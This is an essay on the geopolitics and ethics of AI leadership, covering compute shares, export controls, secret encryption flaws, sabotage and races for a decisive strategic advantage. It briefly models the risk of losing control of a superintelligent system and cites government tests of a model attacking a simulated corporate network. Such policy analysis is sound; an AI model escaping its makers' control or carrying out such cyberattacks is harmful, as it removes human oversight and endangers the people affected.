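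A country can come to depend on foreign AI even if AI produces no new weapon or extraordinary economic growth. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) compares such a country to one that flies its aircraft from borrowed carriers, which the lender may one day withdraw. The paper proposes measuring AI sovereignty partly by what share of the AI computing power a country uses is under its own control. A country that uses 10,000 identical chips and owns 2,000 of them would score 0.2 on this measure.

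This measure leaves out who owns the other 8,000. If the country rents them from ten suppliers in different places, no single supplier can do much damage. If one foreign company owns them all, that company, or a government that can give it orders, could shut down four-fifths of the country's AI. The score is 0.2 in both cases, but Pettit would see much more domination in the second.

### How far ahead the United States is

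The American lead is largest in computing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. That leaves about 18% for all other countries combined. Many of those countries also rent computing power from American firms. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

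Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power depend on whether they include chips smuggled past American export controls. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* leaves them out and puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power, so including them would raise the share to about 7.5%. The gap between China and the United States may widen. Epoch AI expects the Chinese company Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much by 2028 if Huawei cannot obtain foreign memory chips.

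The United States also depends on other countries. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

American models have a much shorter lead. On Epoch AI's measure of general capability, Chinese models have trailed them by four to 14 months since 2023, and by seven months on average. In May 2026, the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, estimated that China's DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind. CAISI's figures show the gap widening, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cites independent measurements that show it staying roughly constant.

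The lead also differs from task to task. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models at one kind of coding, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared that the race had been reset. But when British and American government testers had models attack a simulated corporate network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

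These comparisons cover models that companies have released or are about to release. A state's real lead might be longer if its companies keep stronger models to themselves. And a rival that matched today's American models within a year still could not run nearly as many copies of them, which matters a great deal if AI's power comes from many agents working at once.

### Whether a lead could become decisive

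According to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might produce such an advantage by finding nuclear submarines that now rely on hiding in the ocean, locating every mobile missile launcher, or making a missile defence good enough to stop retaliation. They write that a nation that alone had superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) might be as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs.

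The political scientist James Fearon disagrees in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He thinks AI will not provide a reliable disarming strike or a perfect defence against a well-prepared nuclear state. The defender can build decoys, move weapons at random, disconnect systems from computer networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. The attacker has to defeat all these measures at the first attempt, and can't rehearse against the real target. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani made the same point about rehearsal in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, and argued that even a 95% effective first strike would not change the stakes.

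Suppose a rival has 300 warheads and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. On average, 15 would survive. Raising the chance to 99% would cut that average to three, but the chance of destroying all 300 would still be only about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰). This assumes that each warhead's survival is independent of the others'. But a cyberattack on the network that connects leaders to their weapons might disable them all at once, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani regard cyber operations as perhaps the most plausible route to a successful first strike.

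Other sceptics doubt that intelligence leads easily to victory. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that even a perfect intelligence would not win easily, because militaries adapt to each other. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* adds that systems which excel in controlled settings often fail badly against an active opponent.

Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that superintelligence would speed up all military innovation, so the defences on Fearon's list may be a poor guide to what will work later. They allow for "unknown unknowns", which are hard to rule out, particularly after the scientific surprises of 2026. But the attacker would need to be confident that its new methods worked, and a more intelligent model can't easily provide that confidence without a test. A decisive advantage over a nuclear power therefore seems possible but unlikely,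 while subnuclear dominance is much easier to imagine.

### Verdicts on eight policies

The verdicts below are inferences from the principles of Appiah, Tan and Pettit, none of whom has assessed these policies. The policies are in rough order of how severely each could affect other countries.

| Policy | Appiah | Tan | Pettit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding research and attracting talent | Yes | Yes, if the state does its share to make the rules fair | Yes |
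| Selling AI abroad | Yes | Yes, on fair terms of trade | Yes, if buyers can leave |
| Selling with political conditions | No, if the seller dictates laws | No, if the conditions entrench unfair rules | No, if buyers cannot safely refuse |
| Export controls | Yes, against serious dangers | Only with a justification that those excluded could accept | Yes, if others can still buy or build alternatives |
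| Keeping encryption weaknesses secret | Briefly, while people protect themselves | Briefly, with help for poorer countries | Briefly, and never as a means of control |
| Cutting off dependent countries | Only to stop grave wrongs | Only with fair notice and no unjust loss | Only under rules that they can contest |
| Sabotaging rival projects | Only in defence against a serious attack | Only in defence against a serious attack | Perhaps also against a bid to dominate |
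| Seeking a decisive strategic advantage | No | No, unless others had a fair say in the rules | No |

### Research, talent and sales

The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 aimed to speed up research and data centre construction by reducing regulation. A state that spends its own money on research and data centres takes no option away from anyone, so Pettit would have little to object to at this stage. Appiah would allow this spending to benefit citizens, or even for the sake of their pride.

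Tan would examine the recruitment of foreign talent more closely. Suppose a poor country spends $50,000 of public money on training each of 100 engineers, and 60 move to the leading state. The poor country loses the $3 million it spent on them and the taxes they would have paid. Forbidding them to leave would be much worse, and Appiah's father took it for granted that his children could live wherever they chose. But a visa system that admits engineers while excluding almost everyone else selects the people poor countries most need to keep. The leading state could reasonably contribute to the cost of training them.

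An executive order issued with the Action Plan created the American AI Exports Program. Under the program, the government invites groups of companies to offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, cloud services, models, security measures and applications, and promises to support the packages it selects. All three philosophers could welcome these sales because the sales bring useful technology to people who could not have built it themselves.

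But a complete package may be hard to leave. A hospital that buys its chips, cloud service and diagnostic software together cannot easily replace one of them. Pettit would ask what would happen if the buyer later quarrelled with the seller's government.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, help keep other countries free. Since January 2026, the best of them have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. A country that lost access to American models could switch to an open one and lose only a few months of progress, if it had chips to run it on. The country with 2,000 chips of its own could keep only a fifth of its services going. That might be enough for its hospitals and tax office, in which case the supplier would have much less power over it.

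A country also keeps more freedom by buying chips than by renting access to them. Chips in its own data centre normally keep working after a dispute, but the owner of a cloud service can end access at any time. A leading state that wanted to supply other countries without dominating them would therefore sell chips outright and let buyers run whatever models they liked.

Some supporters of trade see other countries' dependence as an advantage. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, argue for cooperation between the United States and China, but they count the leverage that comes from global dependence on American technology among the benefits of selling chips. A moderate cosmopolitan should be uneasy about this argument because, even if the sale is good for everyone, leverage is useful to the seller only if it can change what the buyer does.

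### When the seller attaches conditions

Some conditions only prevent misuse of the product. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, which Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling. A seller worried about smuggling may reasonably ask to inspect a buyer's data centre and check that the chips are still there. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that chips could report their own location. These checks give the seller little control over the buyer's politics, but a chip that the seller could also switch off remotely would give it a great deal.

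The Action Plan offers American AI to countries willing to join "America's AI alliance" and calls for allies to adopt American export controls. If allies sell China what American firms may not, the plan recommends using secondary tariffs and the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to some goods made abroad with American technology.

Refusing to sell new chips to an uncooperative ally would withdraw an offer. A tariff on that ally's cars would penalise it for a decision about its own trade, and so would replace an option it already had with a worse one. In Pettit's terms, the tariff is alien control unless the ally can contest it. He might accept the tariff if the ally's sales were helping another country prepare an attack, since no country has a sovereign liberty to give such help. But the countries concerned should then agree on what counts as helping, rather than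 let one of them decide for all.

Appiah would object most strongly if the conditions covered laws unrelated to the product, as with the country that had to submit its health laws for approval. Tan would add that a condition may be unfair even if the buyer can refuse it. For example, a poor country might freely agree never to tax foreign AI firms because every other seller demanded the same.

### Export controls

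The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but in December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200 chip, subject to a 25% fee. In January 2026, the US export-control agency began reviewing exports of chips up to the H200's level case by case instead of generally refusing them. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that this change could allow exports of up to a million chips.

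Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s were smuggled into China, which implies that the country had the equivalent of about two million H100s in total at the end of 2025. An H200 has roughly the processing speed of an H100, so a million H200s would increase China's computing power by about half.

The fee is hard to reconcile with the usual defence of the controls, which is that China might use the chips to build weapons, because charging the buyer 25% more doesn't make a chip less dangerous. The fee makes sense if the government judged the danger small enough to tolerate, but then the government needs another reason to refuse the same chip to anyone else.

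Appiah could accept a refusal to sell things that would probably help to kill people, but his example of the nephews and nieces rules out keeping another country poor so that one's own stays ahead. A single export control may serve both purposes, however, and officials may disagree about which one they are pursuing.

Tan would compare the controls to the net across the river. Chinese patients and students lose something because of the controls, so they have standing to ask why they should accept the loss. A serious military danger would be a good answer, but it would justify only controls aimed at military use. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that such controls are difficult to design because military and civilian AI are often functionally identical. A rule that stops an army from buying chips also stops hospitals from buying them. Vaynman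 and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to enforce standards, such as distinct hardware, that would make military systems recognisable.

Their proposal could allow narrower controls, which Tan should welcome. But a cartel of leading states would write rules for countries outside it, and its members could profit from keeping the others out. CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) reports that some developing countries already fear that safety rules will be used to hold them back. These countries would have more reason to accept the rules if they had a vote on them.

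Pettit's main concern is the effect on other countries' options. A state that declines to sell its best chips leaves foreigners free to buy elsewhere or make their own. American controls also limit China's access to the memory and equipment it needs to manufacture chips, and the Dutch government restricts sales of ASML's chipmaking machines to China partly because of American pressure. These measures do more to block China's own development and are harder to defend unless the danger is grave.

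The controls affect other countries as well. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they give governments in Africa and Latin America their most realistic alternative to American suppliers. If the controls crippled Chinese AI, the United States would gain power over dozens of countries that it had no quarrel with. A moderate cosmopolitan who supports the controls on security grounds should therefore want those countries to have another alternative to American suppliers.

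China could impose export controls too. Suppose it required a licence for running its best models on servers abroad, but let foreigners use the same models freely through websites and apps. Nobody would lose access, but from Pettit's point of view the rule would be backwards, because it would restrict the version foreigners could run independently and not the one that depends on servers somebody else controls. An exemption for open-weight models would largely solve this, as long as Chinese companies continued to publish their best work.

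### Secret weaknesses in encryption

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had already reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. On 2 December, the National Security Agency, which protects American communications and spies on foreign ones, had urged everyone to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography. These standards rely on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses.

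Anthropic and OpenAI have not named the algorithms affected by the encryption flaws their models found, and they will not publish their methods (The Rupture Brief, *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always*, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the government had asked them to pause the research, partly because officials feared that China could steal it. According to *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026), the NSA now wants to see any new code-breaking discovery first and may require researchers to have American security clearances.

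Some secrecy is easy to justify. If the companies had published everything at once, criminals could have attacked hospitals and banks in every country before anyone had time to respond. The public warning gave foreigners the most important information, which was that they should change their encryption and what to change it to. Appiah, Tan and Pettit could all accept a delay that gave people time to respond.

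They would judge it differently if the NSA used the delay to read foreign governments' messages. An agency that can read a cabinet's messages is well placed for invigilation, as in the example of the AI treaty, and the cabinet would not know that it needed to object. The independent security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that nobody outside the NSA can know whether "the sword or the shield" is in charge there. No public evidence shows that the agency has exploited these weaknesses, but Pettit objects to foreigners having to rely on its good intentions.

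The United States now has a strong reason of its own to fix the problem, because Americans use the same encryption as everyone else. That reason will weaken as Americans switch to new encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027, but a poor country's ministries may take many years. Meanwhile, the leading state would be safe from the weaknesses but could still exploit them against others. Tan's principles suggest that it should help poorer countries pay for the change. That help would not protect messages that an intelligence agency had already copied and stored.

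The requirement for security clearances would probably exclude many of the companies' foreign researchers, in some cases from work they had begun themselves, and foreign governments would lose some of the people best able to warn them. The requirement might also achieve little. Some experts think Chinese models are only about 90 days behind, and Soghoian said that "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." If that is right, secrecy can allow a few months for repairs but can't support a lasting advantage. A state with a ten-year lead could keep such secrets for much longer, and it would need far stronger safeguards against abusing them.

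### Cutting countries off

OpenAI has excluded users in China from its models. This gave the company little power over them, because they could use DeepSeek and other Chinese systems instead. The same decision would severely harm a country whose hospitals and tax office ran on OpenAI's models and had no substitute.

Appiah's point about routine kindness suggests that a supplier should give its customers enough notice to replace the service. If a country would need two years to build an alternative, a month's notice is hardly better than none, even if the contract allows it. Tan would also ask why the alternative takes so long to build. If the leading state's patents and export controls are part of the reason, it can't treat the country's helplessness as bad luck.

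Some cut-offs are justified. A government that used an AI system to organise a massacre would have no claim to continued service, and Appiah accepts sanctions against genocide. The supplier could still leave hospitals connected. Pettit would care about having a shared procedure for deciding such cases, because a state that decided them alone could threaten any government with a cut-off.

### Sabotage

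Hendrycks and colleagues believe the great powers already live under the threat of sabotage, a condition they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, others could corrupt its training runs with cyberattacks or, at the extreme, bomb its data centres. They compare this to nuclear deterrence and hope the threat will stop any state from trying.

Sabotaging a rival's ordinary research is plainly wrong on all three accounts. It destroys other people's property to preserve a lead, like the break-in that disabled a hospital's diagnostic system. Pettit's theory offers some support for sabotage against a bid to dominate, since no state has a sovereign liberty to control others. This applies equally to the leading state, so if it claims a right to sabotage others' bids for dominance, it has to accept that they may sabotage its own.

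A bid for dominance is hard to tell from ordinary research, since the same data centre might train a military model one day and run medical software the next. A leading state would also be judging its own case, and would be tempted to see a bid for dominance in any rival that was catching up. Clancy and Naugle mention that Iran has already targeted data centres with drones. Such an attack could cut patients off from medical software in countries with no part in the dispute. Sabotage would be hard to justify if a state could instead slow the project by refusing to sell it chips, or settle the matter through inspections.

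### Seeking a decisive strategic advantage

Appiah and Pettit would both condemn a state's attempt to gain a decisive strategic advantage, if we set aside the argument that it must seek supremacy to stop a worse rival from gaining it. Appiah would object because other peoples have a right to govern themselves. Pettit would object because holding such an advantage is wrong even if the state never uses it.

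Tan's verdict is less certain because his principle concerns how the benefits of shared rules are distributed, and a supreme state that gave everyone an equal share might seem to satisfy it. However, other countries could not make the state keep sharing equally, and its citizens alone would decide what counted as fair. Tan demands that people be able to ask for a justification, but this would do little for them if nobody had to answer.

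It is not always clear from official language what a government is seeking. The introduction to the AI Action Plan calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". *Promethean Rivalry* urges the United States to pursue "decisive technical superiority" over China. Superior technology does not necessarily give a state a decisive strategic advantage. The word "unchallenged" is more troubling, because a state can try to build the best models every year while leaving others free to overtake it, but it can stay unchallenged permanently only if they fail on their own or it prevents them from succeeding.

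A government might also approach a decisive advantage without deciding to seek one. Suppose it exports complete AI packages to 100 countries, restricts the equipment they would need to make their own chips, and weakens the only other large supplier. It could defend the first policy as trade and the other two as security, but all three together would leave 100 governments with one supplier and no way to replace it. The government could keep the controls but also sell those countries chips outright, help them run open models, and give them a say in the rules. Its companies might earn less and its diplomats would lose some leverage, but it would still be ahead in AI.

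## Seeking AI supremacy to stop a rival from gaining it

A state might agree that nobody should hold a decisive strategic advantage and still seek one, because it expects a worse state to gain one otherwise. Moderate cosmopolitans can't easily dismiss this argument, since it starts from their own concern for self-government. If one state is going to have unchecked power, foreigners have reason to hope that its leaders face elections, courts and a free press, because its own citizens might then restrain it even though foreigners could not.

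Someone can accept the argument without favouring compatriots. A strict cosmopolitan in Kenya could think that American supremacy would be bad and Chinese supremacy worse. The argument also does not require trust in a benevolent hegemon, because someone who accepts all of Pettit's objections to such a state may still prefer it to a cruel one.

### Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's proposals

In June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, which urged the United States and its allies to build superintelligence first. He predicted that superintelligence would give them a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that a lead of a few months might be enough. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes the bargain he hoped would follow. Once the United States was clearly going to win,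 it would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. China, knowing it had lost, would accept rules on safety and on the spread of the technology.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, report that in November 2024 a commission advising Congress on China recommended an AI programme like the Manhattan Project. At the time, though, most American politicians still wanted only a general technological lead.

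Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a related proposal in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Under this strategy, which he called the "entente", a coalition of democracies would use AI to achieve military superiority, which he hoped they could turn into a lasting advantage. He called the result an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. The physicist Max Tegmark argued in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy was against American security interests whatever one's ethics, and reported that some people privately called it "hegemony".

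Amodei says more about the dangers of the democracies' own power in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described as a sequel to the 2024 essay. He ranks the governments and companies most likely to misuse AI to seize power, placing the Chinese Communist Party first and democracies with competitive AI second. He would still arm the democracies, but only "carefully and within limits", and would forbid them to use AI for mass surveillance or propaganda at home.

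These limits mainly protect a democracy's own citizens, though Amodei also wants the world to treat some offensive uses of autonomous weapons as crimes against humanity. He hopes a predominant coalition could contain autocracies and limit their abuses, but he says little about how foreigners could contest what the coalition did to them.

Amodei's later essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) describes the coalition in more detail. Its members would share chips and chipmaking equipment with one another and deny them to adversaries. They would defend each other, reject AI-powered repression and keep full authority over their own affairs. The coalition would start with democracies and admit other countries that met its standards, ideally until the whole world had joined.

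### Testing the argument

The argument for taking supremacy in order to prevent it needs four premises:

1. If the leading state does not gain a decisive strategic advantage, a rival will.
2. The rival would use it to dominate other countries.
3. The leading state would not dominate them.
4. Nothing less than supremacy would stop the rival.

The evidence that a rival will win is currently weak. The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, and it would be hard for anyone to gain a decisive advantage over a nuclear power, so perhaps nobody will win. Amodei replies that a lead in AI may compound, but while the United States is ahead, compounding makes a Chinese victory less likely. It would be a stronger reason for alarm if China took the lead, or stole the best American models and could run them on a similar scale.

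A rival with AI supremacy might well dominate others. Amodei points to China's surveillance of its citizens and its repression of the Uyghurs, and warns that AI would free autocrats from relying on human enforcers, who sometimes refuse orders. This evidence concerns how the Chinese government treats people under its rule, and its plans for everyone else are harder to know. On Pettit's view, however, those plans are not decisive, because a state with AI supremacy dominates other countries simply by having it.

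But the same must then be true of the leading state. Its defenders can claim only that its domination would be milder, and even that is open to dispute. The magazine Current Affairs accused Amodei of dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, even though the American president had just invaded a sovereign country.

The argument for seeking supremacy also assumes that the leading state will still answer to its citizens after it wins, and winning could change that. Katzke and Futerman point out that the few people in control of a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over their compatriots as well as foreigners. A company, a project leader or part of the security services could use that advantage to carry out a coup. A race makes a coup more likely, because a state in a hurry will work in secret and leave the public out.

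An attempt to gain supremacy could leave third countries worse off even if the leading state would rule more mildly than its rival. Suppose that if the leading state holds back, the rival has a 20% chance of gaining supremacy and there is an 80% chance that nobody does. If the leading state races, the rival's chance falls to 5%, but the leading state's own chance rises to 60%. The race therefore raises the chance that someone will have unchecked power from 20% to 65%. People in a third country such as Kenya would benefit from the race only if the leading state's supremacy were less than a quarter as bad for them as the rival's (0.05 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.20). Citizens of the leading state may not regard their own country's supremacy as bad at all, so they could sincerely recommend a race that people elsewhere have good reason to fear.

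### Pettit's exception and Gädeke's objection

A defender of supremacy might use a narrow exception in Pettit's theory. He thinks dominating a representative state is always bad, but could be justified to stop that state from dominating others or doing some other harm. If a democracy were about to gain unchecked power over its neighbours, they might be entitled to control it until the danger had passed.

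This exception covers only the state that is trying to dominate. A decisive strategic advantage gives its holder power over every country, including those that have not tried to dominate anyone, so China's conduct could not justify American power over Kenya, for example.

Pettit thinks a state that does not represent its people has no claim of its own against outside domination, though its people do. As Gädeke explains, Pettit fears that protecting such states from all outside control could give them a licence for mass murder. He also thinks dominating an oppressive state may leave its people less dominated overall. Someone who regards the Chinese state as oppressive could use this argument to defend American supremacy over it.

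Gädeke rejects this defence. She argues that even people without a vote keep constitutive power, her term for the ability to take over their state's institutions and make the state their own. In her example, a dictator rules a small country that a much stronger neighbour dominates. Rebels overthrow the dictator and set up a better government, but they can carry out their plans only as long as the neighbour is pleased or indifferent. The neighbour therefore dominated the people all along, not just the dictator.

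The same could happen with AI. If the United States gained supremacy because China was a dictatorship, and the Chinese people established a democracy 20 years later, the new government would still depend on American permission, although the reason for American supremacy had gone. Aschenbrenner's bargain has a similar defect. Under a promise not to interfere in China's affairs, the Chinese people would be subject both to their own government, which would be free to repress them, and to the United States, which would still have the power to break the promise.

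Gädeke also asks who would decide that an oppressed people was better off under foreign domination. If the powerful state decides for itself, it is already dominating them, and a good moral reason does not make its power less arbitrary. Outside control can also strengthen local elites. But she accepts that outsiders may interfere with an oppressive government under common institutions that also bind the outsiders.

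Her argument is very persuasive against permanent supremacy, because domination is a continuing relationship and, unlike a single air strike, can't be brief. It is less satisfying in an emergency, when people facing a massacre might prefer an unaccountable rescuer to none and the common institutions she wants may not exist in time. That would be a reason to stop the massacre, but doing so would not require power over every other country.

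### Why a race could be self-defeating

Katzke and Futerman think states could agree to hold back from seeking AI supremacy. Without such an agreement, a state would need supremacy itself to stop a rival from gaining it. They grant the assumptions behind a race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. But they argue that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous.

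A rival that understood the stakes might start a preventive war, attacking data centres or chip factories before the leading state finished its project and gambling that the war would stay limited. A rival that had not noticed the importance of superintelligence would not attack for this reason, but it would not be racing either. The leading state could try to keep its progress secret, but its enormous data centres and electricity use would be hard to hide. The rival might also hold back because it expected to win, but that would mean a close race with no time to spare for safety.

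Better security could stop a rival from keeping up by stealing the leading state's work, but the rival would then have more reason to attack.

An AI system that could defeat every army would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it. It would probably give them a decisive advantage only if it improved too quickly for other states to respond, which would leave its makers very little time to learn how to control it.

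Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the other does. To adapt their illustration, suppose each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p* can expect 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing. It should therefore hold back whenever *p* is above one in nine, a level of confidence that imperfect inspections could provide.

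This result depends on how little the lone racer gains. If a government expected 12 instead of 2 from winning alone, it would do better to race whatever its rival did. It might well expect this if it thought a loss of control was unlikely and doubted its rival would risk a war. The danger of war is also smaller if a state only wants to dominate countries without nuclear weapons.

Inspections may be harder than Katzke and Futerman expected. They thought a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, but Amadori and colleagues note that ordinary technology companies such as Meta and Alibaba now openly aim for superintelligence, so the two may be hard to separate.

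### When a pause serves a state's own interest

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that each decide whether to race to superintelligence or pause, and examine how the choice changes with the harm that losing control would cause. A state that races is faster than one that pauses, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. The researchers chose this figure after looking at surveys of AI experts. The model treats pausing as completely safe.

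A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner. The model has four main variables:

- *C* is the cost to each state if anyone loses control, measured against the value of a safe victory.
- *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A state that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − *W*.
- Δ is the capability gap between the two states.
- σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence.

If both states make the same choice, the one ahead wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). This is 50% if they are level and about 88% if Δ is twice σ.

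If two equal states both pause, with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, each has an even chance of a safe victory, for an expected payoff of 0.5. A state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning to about 82%, but its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), which is less than 0.5 if *C* is above about 1.6. If the rival races, pausing cuts a state's chance of winning to about 18%, so pausing is worthwhile only if *C* is above about 8.9.

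Both states therefore race if *C* is below 1.6, and both pause if it is above 8.9. Between those values, they face a trust dilemma. The model's formulas give the following thresholds for these and other cases.

| Case | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| Equal states, with σ = 0.2 | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 2.2 |
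| Equal states, with *W* = 0.7 | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 5.9 |
| State ahead, with Δ = 0.2 | Always | *C* above 1.4 |
| State behind, with Δ = 0.2 | *C* above 3.6 | *C* above 16.4 |

A large lead gives a state more reason to pause, because it would probably win anyway and extra speed mostly adds danger. The trailing state is harder to persuade to pause. If *C* were 2, the leader would pause and the trailing state would race to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "subversion", and a defender of supremacy could fairly cite it as a reason not to pause alone.

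However, threatening the rival with supremacy would make the problem worse. If losing were less terrible, with *W* at 0.7 instead of 1, the trailing state would join a pause once *C* was above 2.2 instead of 3.6. A leading state that wants its rival to stop should therefore make defeat less frightening.

The model also assumes that governments care only about their own country. Suppose a government puts *C* at 1 when it counts only its own citizens' losses. If it also gave everyone else's losses as much total weight as its citizens' losses, *C* would rise to 2, assuming that the benefits of victory went mainly to its citizens. In a race between equals, that would be enough for it to pause if its rival did. A moderate cosmopolitan government should therefore be more willing to pause than a purely self-interested one.

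These results need some caution. A state that "pauses" in the model can still win, so pausing is closer to a slow, safe programme than to a complete halt. The model has only two states, each choosing once, and Roussel and colleagues expect more competitors to make a pause harder. Nobody knows the true value of *C*. The paper cites statements, polls and official actions from 2023 and 2024 as evidence that governments increasingly fear a loss of control, but President Trump has since revoked one of those actions, an executive order by President Biden. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

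### A balance of power or supremacy

A state can also prevent a rival's supremacy without reaching an agreement or becoming supreme itself. It can refuse to sell chips to the rival, protect its own networks and nuclear deterrent, and help other countries defend themselves. The aim would be a balance in which no state could overpower the rest.

In the early years, this policy may look much like a bid for supremacy. The difference would become clear if the rival verifiably stopped, because a state that wanted a balance could then slow down too, while one that wanted supremacy would carry on. It also matters whether the state helps third countries resist its own power as well as the rival's, for example by selling them chips it cannot switch off.

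Moderate cosmopolitans can support a balance of power because it lets a state defend its citizens, and give their safety extra weight, without taking away other peoples' self-government. They could accept a temporary lead if keeping the balance required one. They can't support supremacy as a goal, because it would put every other people at one state's mercy, including those that threatened nobody.

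Amodei's 2026 coalition falls between the two. Members with their own chips and armies could check one another, which makes it much safer than a single supreme state. But the coalition is meant to put countries that stay outside at a disadvantage, and a neutral country might have to join or go without advanced AI. Moderates could support the coalition more easily if it denied chips only to states that posed a serious danger and gave outsiders a way to contest its decisions.

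A defender of supremacy would answer that a balance may not last. If AI improves itself quickly, a state that settles for parity could within months fall too far behind to catch up. Amodei adds that even a stable balance might divide the world into spheres where autocrats use AI to make their rule permanent. A moderate has to take both dangers seriously. But freeing the people in those spheres would not require one state to rule the rest of the world, and if parity is so fragile, all sides have a strong reason to slow down together.

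If they refuse, and a rival is months away from supremacy and plainly means to use it, a moderate could accept an emergency effort to stop that rival, even if it gave the leading state a decisive advantage for a time. But the emergency would not entitle that state to keep the advantage. Its defenders might promise that it would give up the power once the danger had passed. Other countries would have more reason to believe this promise if they shared control of the project from the start, because they could no longer insist on sharing it after the project succeeded.

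## How a leading state could make its restraint credible

Even if a leading state sincerely promised never to dictate terms, other countries would still be at its mercy. On Pettit's account, a state dominates others when it has power over them that they cannot check, and a promise does not remove that power. The state might also break its promise, or its voters might elect a government that never agreed with it.

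Foreign governments have a recent reason to be cautious. Capacity's *AI bosses caution G7 frontier models are too dangerous to ignore* reports that the Trump administration forced Anthropic's latest models offline under export controls that the company thought unwarranted. Five days later, Amodei called for American leadership in AI. President Emmanuel Macron of France welcomed America's recognition that such models could be dangerous, but criticised the administration's move as "strictly nationalist".

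Reassuring other countries is different from giving up the ability to coerce them. In the example of the free hospital system, the leading state could announce that it will never switch the system off. This might reassure foreign ministers, and it might be true. If the state instead let each country run its own copy on its own servers, it would lose the ability to switch the system off.

Any proposed measure must therefore be judged on both whether it makes abuse less likely and whether it gives other states a check that they control. A law that made American presidents consult Congress before launching an attack might make abuse much less likely without giving other states any such check.

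### Restraint as self-interest

Patell and Guest mostly address the first question. They ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival even if its AI made this easy. Their argument rests on American security and makes no appeal to justice. A preventive war by a frightened adversary could be extremely costly for the United States even if it won. They point out that at times during the Cold War, the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a nuclear war.

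This reasoning has a gap that matters to moderate cosmopolitans. It gives the United States a reason to reassure China, which could start a dangerous war, but little reason to reassure Sierra Leone. It also concerns only threats to a country's survival, so a leading state could follow it and still dictate another country's tax laws. Moderates can borrow the methods, but they have to apply them to weaker countries and milder kinds of coercion.

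Moderate and rooted cosmopolitans would also care about restraint towards undemocratic adversaries for the sake of their people. If Gädeke is right that dominating an unrepresentative state means dominating its people, the government's faults don't excuse the leading state for dominating it.

### Why others might doubt the promise

Patell and Guest describe two problems with any promise about future power. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that the United States now has to consider allies, trade partners and possible retaliation, so its present conduct is little guide to what it would do without those constraints. The second is that penalties can come to matter less. A fine that would hurt today might be trivial to a country that AI had made many times richer.

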